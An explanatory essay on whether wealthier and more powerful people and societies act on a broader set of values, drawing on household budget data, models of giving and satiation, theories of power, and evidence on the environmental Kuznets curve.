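# Do richer and more powerful people and societies act on a broader set of values?

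## The question, its terms and how breadth can be measured

Economists, psychologists and political scientists have all studied what happens to people's aims when their means grow. A household that doubles its income can pursue the same ends on a larger scale, with a bigger house, a better car and more meals out. It can also start to fund something new, such as piano lessons, a cousin's university fees or a shelter for stray dogs. A government that strikes oil has the same choice, and so does a politician who wins a larger majority. The question is which of the two usually happens, and whether the wealth or power causes it. Some writers also infer from the record of rich and powerful humans what increasingly capable AI agents would do.

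### Values, professed and acted on

A value is an end that guides action. Psychologists define the word similarly. Schwartz, in *Understanding values*, describes values as "desirable goals that motivate action" and adds that they hold across particular situations, as honesty does, unlike the wish that a neighbour would return a ladder. Steinert (2023), in *Psychology and Value*, separates these broad goals from "value" in the singular, the quality that makes a house or a painting worth having. The question here concerns only the broad goals.

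People can profess a value without acting on it. For example, someone may tell a survey interviewer that animal suffering matters but not pay extra for eggs from uncaged hens. Income can change the values people act on without changing the ones they profess, and vice versa. A person who always cared about opera but couldn't afford a ticket until she got a pay rise will then act on one more value, although she holds the same values as before. Spending is also imperfect evidence of values, since taxpayers help to fund foreign aid whether or not they care about foreigners.

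Breadth of values means how many different ends, and whose interests, an agent devotes real resources or effort to. An agent is anyone or anything that makes choices, such as a person, a household, a government or perhaps a machine.

### Three kinds of breadth

That definition covers at least three quantities: the number of ends an agent funds, the size of its moral circle (the beings whose interests it counts for their own sake), and the share of its resources that goes to others. A farmer who keeps his cows healthy only because healthy cows give more milk has not included them in his moral circle. A hypothetical household shows how one of these quantities can change without the others.

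| Yearly spending | Income of $40,000 | Income of $80,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Housing | $20,000 | $32,000 |
| Food | $16,000 | $20,000 |
| Travel | $0 | $16,000 |
| Music lessons | $0 | $8,000 |
| Help for a sister's family | $4,000 | $2,000 |
| Animal shelter | $0 | $2,000 |
| Number of ends funded | 3 | 6 |
| Share going outside the household | 10% | 5% |

The richer household funds twice as many ends, and its moral circle has grown to include stray animals, assuming it helps them for their own sake. Yet the share it spends on others has halved, the dollar amount is unchanged, and the sister is worse off. The opposite can also happen. If a widow sells her house and gives nearly everything she has to one hospital, the share she spends on others approaches 100 percent while the number of ends she funds falls to about one. Anyone who claims that money makes people more generous, or more selfish,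 needs to specify which of these quantities they mean.

### Counting ends

A plain count of ends treats a five-dollar donation and a mortgage as equals. The effective number of ends corrects for this by taking account of how evenly an agent spreads its budget. It is one divided by the sum of the squared budget shares:

N = 1 / (p₁² + p₂² + … + pₖ²)

where p₁ is the share of the budget going to the first end, p₂ the share going to the second, and so on through all k ends. A budget split 90/10 gives 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82, and 1/0.82 is about 1.22. A budget split 50/50 gives 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, and so an effective number of 2. The household in the table goes from about 2.4 to about 3.7.

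The reasoning behind the formula comes from Jost's *Entropy and diversity*, written for ecologists counting species. Suppose an agent divides its budget equally among D ends. Each share is 1/D, each squared share is 1/D², and the D squares add up to 1/D. The effective number for an uneven budget is the D whose equal split would give the same sum of squares, so it equals 1 divided by that sum. A household with an effective number of 3.7 therefore spreads its money about as widely as if it funded 3.7 ends equally.

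Squaring the shares gives more weight to the big items. Jost treats the formula as one of a family that differ in how much weight they give to rare and common things. For the 90/10 budget, the version that ignores size gives 2, the one that weights each end exactly by its share gives about 1.38, and the sum-of-squares version gives 1.22. The extra weight on big items matters a good deal for the very rich. If a billionaire who has spent everything on himself now gives 1 percent to malaria nets, his sum-of-squares score rises only from 1 to 1.02, though the nets may save lives. Dollar amounts therefore have to be reported alongside the effective number.

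Different budgets can also have the same score. Political scientists use the same formula to count parties, and notes from Trinity College Dublin cite a demonstration that a system with three, eight or 23 parties can score 3.00. Similarly, a budget split equally among three ends scores 3, and so does one that gives half to one end and a sixth to each of three others. The score also does not depend on whose ends the money serves. A man who divides his money equally between wine and watches scores 2, as does one who divides it equally between his own needs and famine relief.

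The most awkward problem is deciding what counts as one end. If an analyst splits every category into two equal halves, the effective number doubles, although nobody has changed what they do. The average American household budget for 2025, in the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Consumer Expenditures* (2026), has 14 headings, and their shares give an effective number of about 5.4. Housing takes 33.9 percent, and replacing that heading with the Bureau's own five subheadings (shelter, utilities, household operations, supplies and furnishings) raises the effective number to about 8.2. Comparisons between rich and poor therefore make sense only with one fixed list of categories. Even then, a category of spending is a stand-in for an end, since one house can serve comfort, status and the children's schooling at once.

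### Amounts and shares

Income elasticity, e, is the percentage change in spending on something, or in willingness to pay for it, when income rises by one percent. The share of income spent on it then changes by about (e − 1) percent. If e is between 0 and 1, spending rises but its share of income falls. Both rise only if e is above 1. For example, suppose a household earns $50,000, spends $10,000 of it on food and has an income elasticity of 0.5 for food. A ten percent raise brings its income to $55,000 and its food spending to about $10,500, so food's share of income falls from 20 to 19.1 percent.

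Food is the classic case of a good whose share of income falls as income rises, a pattern economists call Engel's law. *Percent of Income Spent on Food Falls as Income Rises* (Tuttle and Kuhns 2016) traces the law to the nineteenth-century statistician Ernst Engel, who found the pattern in household budgets. *Food spending as a share of income declines as income rises*, from the US Department of Agriculture (USDA), reports that in 2024 the lowest-earning fifth of American households spent $5,498 on food, or 33.0 percent of income before tax, while the highest-earning fifth spent $16,989, or 6.4 percent. The top fifth had about sixteen times the income of the bottom fifth and spent about three times as much on food, which implies an income elasticity of roughly 0.4.

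The same arithmetic applies to generosity. If giving has an income elasticity of 0.5, the rich give more dollars than the poor but a smaller share of their income, so either group can be called more generous. The result can also reverse depending on whether giving is divided by spending or by income. For 2016, the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics reported average "cash contributions" of $558 in the lowest income fifth and $5,233 in the highest. As a share of household spending, the five groups from poorest to richest gave 2.2, 3.9, 2.7, 2.9 and 4.7 percent, so the top fifth gave the largest share. As a share of pre-tax income, they gave about 4.9, 4.9, 2.6, 2.2 and 2.6 percent, so the two poorest groups gave the largest share. The results differ because households in the lowest fifth spent an average of $25,138 but reported an average income of only $11,389. Many of them presumably had savings,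 loans or family help to draw on, in which case their income understates their means.

"Cash contributions" is a loose measure of concern for others because the Bureau includes alimony, child support and birthday money. Gifts to charities, excluding those to churches and schools, made up 11.5 percent of the total in the lowest fifth and 29.5 percent in the highest.

### Wealth, power and accountability

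Wealth is control over money and property, and power is control over outcomes that matter to other people. A lottery winner who lives quietly has wealth but not much power, whereas a border guard on a modest salary can decide whether a family enters the country. Each often leads to the other, so real cases tend to involve both, but they may affect people differently. Extra money lets people spend more, while power changes how others behave towards its holder and, some psychologists argue, how much attention the holder pays to them.

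Accountability is the extent to which others can reward, punish or remove someone who holds power. An elected mayor who opens a clinic in a poor district may care about the poor, or she may want their votes. A mayor with the same budget who was appointed for life doesn't need votes, so his spending is better evidence of how broad or narrow his values are. Gaining power often also changes accountability. A general who seizes the state gains power and loses most of his accountability. If he then governs for himself and his cousins, we cannot tell from his conduct alone which change was responsible.

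### Why comparing rich and poor can mislead

Even if rich people act on more values than poor people, wealth may not have broadened their values. The difference could be a selection effect, which arises when certain kinds of people are more likely to become rich or powerful. For example, if ruthless managers win more promotions, chief executives will be more ruthless than their staff even if the top job has never changed anyone's character.

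In the American budget data, income groups also differ in education, household size and age. In 2016, the person the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics used to represent each household had been to college in 88 percent of households in the highest income fifth, against 48 percent in the lowest. The average household had 3.1 members in the highest fifth and 1.6 in the lowest. The poorer fifths are also older on average, so comparing rich and poor households partly means comparing younger and older ones. Households headed by someone aged 75 or over put 7.5 percent of their spending into cash contributions, a larger share than any income fifth, although their average income was only $35,178.

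Reverse causation is the possibility that acting on broader values leads to wealth or power. A merchant who deals fairly with strangers may prosper because they trust him, a politician may win office by taking up the causes of many groups, and a tolerant country may attract trade and talent. In each case, breadth and success would be linked even though success had not broadened anyone's values. Researchers therefore find it especially useful to study windfalls, which are money or revenue that arrives without effort. Winning a lottery does not depend on a person's character, although only people who buy tickets can win.

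A pattern that holds across individuals need not hold across countries, and vice versa. Studies of national averages had found that spending spreads more evenly over different goods as countries grow richer, and researchers took this as evidence about households. Chai, Kiedaisch and Rohde (2021), in *The saturation of household spending diversity and emergent properties of representative households*, tested this inference on British household budgets from six years between 1990 and 2015. They measured how evenly each household spread its spending, then sorted households into 50 income groups and did the same for each group's average budget. Among individual households, evenness rose with income up to a point and then fell, as richer households concentrated their spending on particular things. In the group averages, it either kept rising or began to fall only at a higher income. The pattern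 also appeared when they measured evenness by the sum of squared spending shares.

The explanation is that rich households concentrate on different things. Chai and colleagues illustrate this with a Mr Brown and a Mrs Jones, who have the same income and opposite tastes. To use made-up numbers, suppose that while poor, each spends 60 percent on food, 20 percent on books and 20 percent on gardening, an effective number of about 2.3. Once rich, both spend 20 percent on food, but Brown spends 70 percent on books and 10 percent on gardening, and Jones does the reverse. Each now has an effective number of about 1.9. Their average budget is 20/40/40, which scores about 2.8, so the average has become broader even though each person's spending has narrowed. The British study covers consumer goods and leaves out savings, some housing costs and the households with the very highest incomes, so it doesn't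 show what billionaires do with their fortunes. It does show that individual behaviour can't be inferred directly from national averages.

Changes over time can differ from both kinds of comparison. Americans spent 10.4 percent of their disposable income on food in 1997 and 9.7 percent in 2025, according to USDA's *U.S. consumers spent 9.7 percent of their disposable personal income on food*. That change is much smaller than the gap between rich and poor households in a single year. Getting richer along with everyone else also differs from getting richer than one's neighbours, because prices, customs and laws change too.

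Economic theory can show what follows from stated assumptions. Country data, value surveys, giving records and comparisons of rich and poor can establish patterns but seldom causes. Studies of windfalls and laboratory experiments come closer to isolating causes. Historical cases and the conduct of officials and governments can show what people did with real power, though usually many things were changing at once. Tests of AI models can establish how those models behave under test conditions.

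## Why more resources could widen or narrow what an agent pursues

The simplest argument that more resources widen what people pursue is that people meet urgent wants first. A family that can barely pay for food and rent spends almost nothing on concerts or helping strangers, even if it cares about both. As its income grows, an extra dollar of groceries matters less to the family, until it would rather spend that dollar on a concert and, later, on helping strangers.

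In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), the economist John Maynard Keynes applied the idea to whole societies. He expected living standards in the leading countries to become four to eight times as high in a century. By then, he thought, people might have satisfied their "absolute" needs, the ones they feel whatever their neighbours have. It would still make sense to strive for others after it had stopped making sense to strive for oneself. But the rich of his own day did not encourage him, because he thought most of them had failed disastrously to use their freedom to live well.

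Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) considers a future in which advanced AI has made some people millions of times richer. It argues that self-interested wants are usually satisfied quickly and altruistic ones more slowly, so even a person with a weak wish to do good might eventually spend almost everything on it. That person's spending would first widen to include altruistic aims, then narrow until it went almost entirely to them.

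### A worked example

Suppose an agent divides its yearly income y among its own consumption c, a village library h and a fund g that saves lives abroad. It chooses the amounts that maximise

ln c + 0.05 ln(h + 2000) + 0.00001 g

where c + h + g = y and no amount can be negative. The numbers are invented. Consumption and the library are satiable values, ends for which extra resources matter less and less. The fund is a linear value, an end for which each extra unit of resources counts as much as the last.

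The agent puts each dollar where it adds most. An extra dollar of consumption adds 1/c, an extra dollar for the library adds 0.05/(h + 2000), and an extra dollar for the fund always adds 0.00001. The library's first dollar adds 0.05/2000, or 1/40,000. A dollar of consumption adds more than that as long as the agent consumes less than $40,000, so until then the library gets nothing.

Above $40,000, the agent divides its money so that an extra dollar adds as much when spent on consumption as when given to the library, which means 1/c = 0.05/(h + 2000). About 95 cents of each extra dollar go to consumption and 5 cents to the library. This continues until an extra dollar for either adds only 0.00001, the same as a dollar given to the fund. At that point consumption is $100,000 and the library's grant is $3,000, so the threshold for the fund is $103,000, and every dollar above that goes to the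 fund.

| Income | Own consumption | Library | Fund | Effective number of ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $40,000 | $40,000 | $0 | $0 | 1.00 |
| $100,000 | $97,143 | $2,857 | $0 | 1.06 |
| $200,000 | $100,000 | $3,000 | $97,000 | 2.06 |
| $1 million | $100,000 | $3,000 | $897,000 | 1.23 |
| $100 million | $100,000 | $3,000 | $99,897,000 | 1.00 |

Breadth peaks at an income of about $200,000, where the agent spends roughly as much on itself as on the fund. At $100 million its budget is as concentrated as it was at $40,000, but it still funds three ends and has not cut spending on the two besides the fund. Its moral circle is also wider than it was at $40,000, assuming it cares about the people the fund saves.

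Without the fund, the effective number would climb to about 1.10 and stay there. The agent with $100 million would give the library almost $4.8 million instead of $3,000. Whether breadth falls at the highest incomes thus depends on whether any value is linear. A second linear fund would get nothing at any income if its dollars counted for even 1 percent less than the first fund's. As with the British households, a society of such agents could still be broad if they had different favourite funds.

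### Which values satiate

A value can take over a budget if it satiates more slowly than the others, even if it is not strictly linear. Carroll (2000), in *Why Do the Rich Save So Much?*, models a consumer for whom holding wealth satiates more slowly than spending it. In the version he solves, the consumer saves nothing until lifetime wealth reaches one unit, then saves about 35 percent of it at two units and 71 percent at ten. The share approaches 100 percent as wealth grows.

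Carroll has some evidence that people do reach a limit on how much they want to consume. When Carroll wrote, press reports put Bill Gates's fortune at $40 billion. With a ten percent return, Gates would have had to spend over $10 million a day on goods and services that don't last just to stop getting richer. In American surveys, almost none of the rich, elderly people without children said they usually spent more than their income. Their saving is therefore hard to explain as a way to fund their own future consumption or provide for heirs.

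It is harder to establish what they were saving for. Rich people have told interviewers and biographers that they wanted power, that money was a way of keeping score, or that they meant to give it away. Carroll points out that all these motives lead to much the same saving. Forethought makes a similar objection to its own argument, noting that someone might want 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000 years, or collect galaxies for the sake of owning them. The table in the worked example would be the same if the fund were for building shrines to the agent.

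Forethought also compares the argument with what billionaires give now. It estimates their total wealth at around $16 trillion, which would yield $800 billion a year at a 5 percent return. They give around $50 billion a year, or about 6 percent of that income. The comparison is rough because some of them will give later. Andrew Carnegie, for example, gave away over 90 percent of his fortune before he died. Still, 6 percent would be surprisingly low if altruism regularly came to dominate the spending of people this rich. Forethought concludes that the altruistic share of spending will probably grow but may not become the majority. The same arithmetic comes up in a debate over whether an AI with only a trace of kindness towards humans would leave them anything.

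Breadth can also fall because tastes are uneven, even if no value satiates unusually slowly. Chai and colleagues built a model to explain their British findings, in which poor households all concentrate on the same necessities and move towards their personal tastes as they get richer. In the data, the number of kinds of goods that households buy rises steeply with income at first and then levels off. Richer households keep buying many kinds of goods but put more of their money into a few.

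### Status, prices and the pleasure of giving

Unlike the agent in the worked example, most people care what their neighbours have. Keynes conceded that the desire to feel superior to others may be insatiable, because the general standard of living keeps rising. Hopkins and Kornienko (2004), in *Running to Keep in the Same Place*, model people who care about their rank in the consumption of one status good, so how much each should spend on it depends on how much everyone else spends. In their model, when the whole society gets richer, almost everyone spends more on the status good, and people at any given income are worse off than before.

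A crude way to add this to the example is to count only consumption above a standard s that the neighbours set, so that ln c becomes ln(c − s). If s rises by $50,000, both thresholds rise by the same amount, so an agent whose own income also rose by $50,000 gives no more to the library or the fund than before. Inequality among neighbours may also matter. Hopkins, in *Cardinal Sins?*, finds that when people's preferences are rivalrous, greater inequality can raise conspicuous consumption at most income levels. However, spending on status can also serve a good cause, as when a donor pays for a hospital wing that carries their name.

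Changes in prices can also change what an agent pursues. If saving a life abroad cost half as much, the fund's threshold would fall from $103,000 to $50,500. An agent with $60,000 would go from giving the fund nothing to giving it $9,500, and would cut what it gives the library from about $950 to $500. An observer might conclude that the agent had come to care more about foreigners and less about books, though neither its values nor its income had changed. In Carroll's model, raising the tax on bequests from 40 to 80 percent increases the lifetime wealth at which people start to leave anything from about 1.3 units to about 2.2.

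Getting richer can itself increase what people must give up to act on a value. A surgeon who earns $300 an hour gives up far more income by serving soup on a weekday than a student does. Economic growth makes cleaning up pollution more affordable but also creates more pollution, so the air improves only if cleanup efforts grow faster than the pollution.

How much an agent gives also depends on how much others give. Suppose the 2,000 in the formula is money that others already give to the library. A rich agent in the example wants the library to have $5,000 in all, so it gives $3,000. If the government adds another $1,000, the agent cuts its gift to $2,000, and the cutoff below which agents give nothing rises from $40,000 to $60,000. Economists call this crowding out. It is complete here because the agent cares only about how much the library has, which they call pure altruism. But if others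 gave more to the linear fund, the agent's gift to it would not change, since each dollar would still count as much as before.

Andreoni (1990) argues in *Impure Altruism and Donations to Public Goods* that if people gave only out of pure altruism, the fraction contributing to any public good would shrink towards zero in a large economy. This is hard to reconcile with the number of people who give to the American Red Cross. He therefore allows for warm glow, the satisfaction people get from the act of giving. A donor who feels it won't treat a government grant as a perfect substitute for her own gift. In a common version of the theory, the first dollar a person gives brings so much satisfaction that even the poorest give something.

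People who give for the "warm glow," the pleasure of giving, could spend on more causes than they care about. A man who sends $20 to each of ten charities because he likes to give may not care much about the people any of them help. If that pleasure fades with each gift, his desire to give would also be satiable, even if the need was practically endless.

In *Why Do People Give?*, Ottoni-Wilhelm, Vesterlund and Xie (2014) tested how much of giving is warm glow. They paired each participant with a child whose home had suffered a serious fire. Participants could pay for books for the child, and the experimenters paid for some too. When the experimenters' contribution was small, moving a dollar of participants' own money to the book fund led them to cut their gifts by 97 cents on average. When the contribution was large, the average cut was 82 cents. Purely altruistic participants would have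 cut their gifts by the full dollar in both cases. The researchers estimated that the warm-glow motive was less than a twentieth as strong as altruism, and that only nine percent of participants gave purely for the glow.

The experiment made each child's books depend on one participant, which favours altruism as a motive. In theory, as others give more, the altruistic reason for a donor to give another dollar weakens, while the warm glow of giving remains. Donors to a huge charity may therefore have different motives from the people in this experiment.

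Finally, the formula in the example is fixed, whereas people's values can change as their circumstances change. Keynes predicted that once saving no longer mattered to society, people would come to see the love of money as a kind of illness. The political scientist Ronald Inglehart also tied values to prosperity in his scarcity hypothesis, which says that people most value whatever is in short supply. Such changes may not continue in one direction. Forethought suggests that liberal values may have spread because they suit post-industrial economies, in which case a different economy could favour different values.

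### What power adds

Money is one kind of means, and power is another. *Power-Dependence Relations* (Emerson, 1962) treats power as a feature of a relationship, in which A's power over B equals B's dependence on A. B depends on A more if B badly wants something that A controls, and less if B can get it elsewhere. A builder who needs a loan depends heavily on the only bank in town. A person can therefore shift the balance of power in her favor by having others need her more or by needing them less.

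One effect of power is to remove constraints. A junior officer who thinks prisoners deserve better food can do little about it, but once he runs the prison he can order it. Power, much like income in the example, lets him act on a value he already held.

Some constraints are internal, and removing them does not necessarily help people act on their weaker values. In *Drunk, Powerful, and in the Dark*, the psychologists Hirsh, Galinsky and Zhong argue that power, alcohol and anonymity all make competing responses less salient, so people act on whichever response is most salient, whether it is kind or cruel. If they are right, a powerful person may act on fewer values at any one moment, because the considerations that would have held her back no longer come to mind.

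Less inhibition can still bring out decent values. *On the benign qualities of behavioral disinhibition* (2011) presents evidence that disinhibition could weaken people's pleasure in getting more than they deserve when an authority or a co-worker nudges them to enjoy it. But the finding is about disinhibition in general, not specifically disinhibition caused by wealth or power, and people who feel less pleased with an unfair gain may still keep it.

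Power also removes dependence on other people, and with it a reason to serve their values. For example, a king who borrows from foreign merchants to pay his army might keep their roads safe and tolerate their religion so that they keep lending. If he then finds silver in his own hills, he can stop doing both. His moral circle hasn't shrunk, because he never cared about the merchants for their own sake, but he now spends resources on fewer people's interests. As this example shows, wealth can also remove dependence. Keynes aimed his complaint at people with an independent income and no duties or ties.

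Magee and Smith argue in *The social distance theory of power* that powerful people feel more distant from others because they depend less on others than others do on them. They use this to predict how readily powerful people respond to others and let themselves be influenced, and how closely their behaviour matches their own values. A closer match would benefit other people only if acting on those values was good for them.

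Dependence can also change people's values. In one such process, which Emerson calls "cost reduction", the weaker party comes to think differently about what the stronger one demands, so that complying hurts less. Forethought gives the example of the Mormon Church, which had endorsed polygamy on religious grounds. Under heavy pressure from the US government, its president announced a revelation against the practice in 1890, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. Someone who gains power may therefore keep values he first adopted under pressure.

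Dependence does not always serve good ends, either. Emerson notes that a person who depends on someone else for love and respect may follow them into crime. Independence would be an improvement for such a person.

### Telling the accounts apart

These accounts overlap, but they predict different things:

- If people simply meet urgent wants first, a raise should start new kinds of spending without cutting the old ones, and a pay cut should reverse this, with the latest additions going first. If prosperity has changed their values, the new spending should develop more slowly and outlast the money.
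- If one value satiates more slowly than the rest, the very rich should each concentrate on a single end, and their spending on other ends should grow much more slowly than their wealth.
- If status keeps people spending on themselves, a raise for one household should widen its spending more than the same raise for everybody.
- Purely altruistic donors should cut their gifts when a government starts to fund the same cause. Donors who give for the warm glow should mostly carry on.
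- If power lifts outside constraints, powerful people should differ from one another more than powerless people do, each in the direction of the values they already held. If it works by disinhibition, the same official should be generous or selfish depending on what is in front of her.
- If power matters because it ends dependence, people who gain it should neglect those they no longer need, and should start to serve them again when the need returns. A ruler who cared about those people for their own sake would have served them throughout.

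## National income and pollution

The environmental Kuznets curve is the claim that pollution rises with income per person up to some level and then falls, as cleanup begins to outpace the pollution that growth creates. It is named after the economist Simon Kuznets, who suggested in 1955 that income inequality follows a similar path. If the claim is true, countries that get richer start to put resources into reducing pollution, a goal they had neglected.

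### Origins

*The environmental Kuznets curve after 25 years* (Stern, 2015) traces the idea to an argument about trade. Critics of the proposed North American Free Trade Agreement said the growth it brought would damage Mexico's environment. In 1991, the economists Gene Grossman and Alan Krueger argued the opposite, using measurements of air pollution from cities around the world. They related each pollutant to national income per person, controlling for site features, a time trend and the country's openness to trade. Sulphur dioxide and fine smoke peaked at incomes of about $4,000 to $5,000 per person, close to Mexico's at the time. Suspended particles appeared to decline even at low incomes.

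The World Bank's *World Development Report 1992* (1992) made the idea popular. It argued that as people got richer, they would demand a better environment and have more to invest in improving it. It also called for strong policies and institutions, rather than relying on growth alone. The economist Wilfred Beckerman went further that year, writing that "the best – and probably the only – way" for most countries to get a decent environment was to become rich.

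The research behind the Bank's report was less encouraging. Nemat Shafik had compared ten indicators across countries. Access to clean water and urban sanitation improved with income, and local air pollution peaked at incomes between $3,000 and $4,000. But deforestation had no relation to income, and as incomes rose, rivers got dirtier and municipal waste and carbon dioxide per person kept increasing.

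Simulations that assumed the curve holds still showed global environmental damage rising for a long time. Several early estimates put the turning point near average world income, so some readers also expected the world to get cleaner soon. But most people's incomes were well below that average, which a small number of rich people pull up.

### The regression and its turning point

Most later studies estimate some version of this equation:

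E = a + g + b₁Y + b₂Y² + error

Here E is the natural logarithm of pollution in a given country and year, and Y is the natural logarithm of income per person. The term a differs between countries and accounts for whatever is fixed about each one, such as its climate. The term g changes from year to year and accounts for whatever affects all countries at once, such as a new technology.

Because both quantities are in logarithms, the slope of the curve, b₁ + 2b₂Y, is the income elasticity of pollution. Pollution peaks where the slope is zero, at Y = −b₁/(2b₂), or exp(−b₁/(2b₂)) in dollars. If b₁ is 4 and b₂ is −0.2, the peak is at Y = 10, or about $22,000. With these values, 1 percent growth in income would raise pollution by about 0.6 percent in a country with an income of $5,000 per person and lower it by about 0.3 percent at $50,000.

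Small changes in the estimates can move the turning point a long way. If b₂ were −0.18 instead of −0.2, the peak would come at about $67,000. A study can therefore find a statistically clear bend in the curve and still put the peak at an income that no country has reached. Stern cites two economists who announced conclusive evidence of a curve for carbon dioxide, although the average turning point in their sample was $378,000.

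Quantities that drift over time can also appear related when they aren't. Two researchers generated artificial series with no connection to each other and found an "environmental Kuznets curve" in 40 percent of cases, so some of the published support for the curve may be spurious. *Economic Development, Carbon Emissions and Climate Policies* (Bettarelli, Furceri and colleagues, 2025) reports that surveys of the field cover about 200 articles, of which about 80 percent support the curve. This is weaker evidence than it looks because about 40 percent of the articles examine a single country and another 40 percent examine a small or similar group of countries.

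### Why pollution might turn down

Economists divide the effect of growth on pollution into three parts. The scale effect is the extra pollution from producing more of everything. The composition effect comes from changes in the mix of industries, and the technique effect comes from cleaner inputs and processes.

Suppose heavy industry makes up half of a country's output and causes all its pollution. If output doubles and nothing else changes, pollution doubles from 100 units to 200. If heavy industry's share also falls from 50 to 40 percent, pollution rises only to 160. If factories then halve their pollution per unit of output, it falls to 80. The change in the mix alone would not have reduced pollution, because heavy industry still grew.

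The composition effect may not even reduce pollution. *Growth, Structural Transformation and Carbon Emissions* (2025), which covers almost 100 countries from 1960 to 2017, reports that carbon emissions per dollar of output were higher as workers moved into manufacturing and services. The association was weaker where manufacturing and knowledge-intensive services already employed many people. Stern concludes from other studies that most reductions come from changes in technique, especially those aimed directly at emissions. Poorer countries often adopt these soon after richer ones. For example, by the early 1990s most developed countries and many poorer ones had substantially cut the lead in their petrol.

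The economists Pasten and Figueroa found a condition that links the path of pollution to preferences and technology. They consider a typical consumer who likes goods and dislikes pollution, in an economy that makes goods using pollution and other inputs, such as machines. As the other inputs grow, pollution rises if and only if

1/σ > η

where σ measures how easily producers can replace pollution with other inputs, and η measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value to the consumer.

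The condition compares two effects of growth on the benefit of polluting a little more. A country with more machines can make more goods from each extra unit of pollution, but its richer consumers value each additional good less. In the simplest version, when added machines raise output by one percent, the first effect increases the benefit by 1/σ percent and the second reduces it by η percent. Pollution rises if the first effect is larger.

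If σ and η never change, pollution can't rise and then fall, but it can if η grows with consumption. Suppose σ is always 1 and η equals yearly consumption divided by $20,000. Pollution then rises until consumption reaches $20,000 and falls after that. The consumer disliked pollution just as much when she was poor, but she needed goods more. The curve can therefore appear without any change in values. Likewise, the agent in the earlier worked example began to fund a library once its own consumption had reached $40,000, though its values hadn't changed.

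Models of this kind usually assume that polluters pay the full cost of the harm they do. Stern finds this assumption implausible. Actual pollution also depends on whether governments make polluters pay.

### Where the curve holds and where it fails

To avoid some of the statistical problems, Stern and his colleagues compared growth rates over two to four decades. They asked whether pollution grew faster in countries whose economies grew faster, and whether that link was weaker in richer countries. They also allowed for the tendency of countries with high initial pollution to improve more quickly.

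| Pollutant | Period | Effect of 1% income growth at average income | Turning point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine particles in the air | 1990–2010 | +0.01% | $7,018 |
| Sulphur dioxide emissions | 1971–2005 | +0.85% | $101,000 |
| Carbon dioxide emissions | 1971–2010 | +0.89% | $2.6 million |

The turning points are imprecise (the one for particles has a standard error of $5,414), but they differ greatly between pollutants. Growth appears to reduce fine particles in richer countries, while the other two turning points are above the incomes in the data. Sulphur emissions also fell by about 1 percent a year for reasons unrelated to growth. In a rich country with slow growth, sulphur emissions could therefore fall even though growth was pushing them up.

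Particles also differ from the other two in that the data measure their concentration in the air, not how much a country emits. Early in development, industry and people crowd into a few cities, and later they spread out. The air in the worst places can therefore improve while national emissions are still rising.

Bettarelli and colleagues find a much lower turning point for carbon dioxide. Using data on 191 countries from 1989 to 2022, they estimate that emissions per person peak at an average income of about $25,000. The Brussels think tank Bruegel's short summary of the study, *Yes, there is an Environmental Kuznets Curve* (2025), gives turning points of $35,000 to $50,000 for advanced economies such as France and the United States, and $5,000 to $18,000 for emerging economies. China and India were still below their turning points.

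The disagreement with Stern may come partly from the dates of the data. American emissions per person began a lasting decline in the early 2000s, and the newer data include twelve more years of it. Methods also matter, because Bettarelli and colleagues estimated the turning points for individual countries without the term that absorbs worldwide changes in each year. Some of the improvement they attribute to income may therefore have come from new technology. In their analysis of the 39 advanced economies alone, the curve flattened only partially.

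*Beyond Income* (2026), which covers 128 countries from 1990 to 2022, puts the average turning point for carbon dioxide at only about $4,628, adjusted for price differences between countries. But this estimate holds energy use constant, and growth usually increases energy use. Across these countries, one percent more energy use went with about 1.04 percent more emissions, so a country could pass the turning point and still emit more each year. Consistent evidence for the curve came mainly from countries with little industry.

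Climate policy considerably weakens the link between income and emissions. At the average income in the 191-country sample, one percent of growth goes with a 1.41 percent rise in emissions per person. Bettarelli and colleagues estimate that this falls to 1.07 percent when policy is one standard deviation stricter. The relationship tends to disappear where policy is stricter still, for instance with a carbon tax of at least $6 a tonne. Carbon taxes had a larger effect than emissions trading. These estimates use each country's average policy over the whole period, so they may also reflect other differences between countries, such as plentiful hydropower.

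### Pollution moved abroad

A country can also reduce its own pollution by importing dirty goods instead of making them. Suppose a rich country closes a steel mill that emits 10 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year and buys the same steel from a foreign mill that emits 15 million. Its territorial emissions, those released within its borders, fall by 10 million tonnes. Its consumption-based emissions, which include those from making its imports and exclude those from making its exports, rise by 5 million tonnes, as do world emissions. If this explained the falling curve, rich countries would have shifted harm to foreigners without reducing it.

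The 191-country study uses territorial emissions, so it cannot rule this out. A comparison of 58 countries from 2007 to 2015 used both territorial and consumption-based figures and found only weak evidence that emissions stop rising with income in the richest countries.

However, consumption-based figures don't show how much pollution has moved. Suppose two countries trade identical cars, one for one. Making a car emits 5 tonnes in the rich country and 8 tonnes in the poor one, which burns more coal. The rich country is then a net importer of 3 tonnes per car, although no factory has moved. Stern reports that studies designed to isolate the effect of moving production found that it did little, if anything, to reduce developed countries' emissions. Trade in electricity between American states may be an exception, since it could have let richer states cut their carbon emissions.

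### Does cleaner air show wider values?

When a society starts funding cleaner air, it funds one more goal, but that doesn't necessarily mean its people care about more people than before, because they also have selfish reasons to want clean air. A rich banker and a poor street vendor in the same city breathe much of the same air. Voters who support a ban on smoky fuel may be thinking of their own lungs and their children's asthma.

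The pattern across pollutants fits this explanation. Particles do much of their harm near their source, and they have the clearest turning point. Carbon dioxide warms the whole planet, so a country that cuts its emissions bears the cost while most of the benefit goes to people elsewhere or not yet born. If richer societies were coming to care much more about foreigners and future generations, carbon emissions should have turned down earlier than they did. Municipal waste also fits, since a city can send its rubbish somewhere its richer residents don't have to see it.

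This comparison is weaker because the pollutants differ in how much they cost to reduce, as well as in whom they harm. Factories can filter particles out of smoke, but for a long time the main ways to cut carbon dioxide were to use less energy or switch fuels. A society that cared equally about both harms would still have started with the one that was cheaper to reduce. Pollution may also fall for reasons that have little to do with concern for the environment, such as drivers buying cars that burn less fuel to save money.

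Regulation is better evidence of a shared aim, because no one person can buy clean air for a whole city. But a richer country may regulate more because it has more inspectors, better courts and more reliable measurements. Its citizens may have wanted clean air just as much before their government could deliver it.

### Willingness to pay for nature

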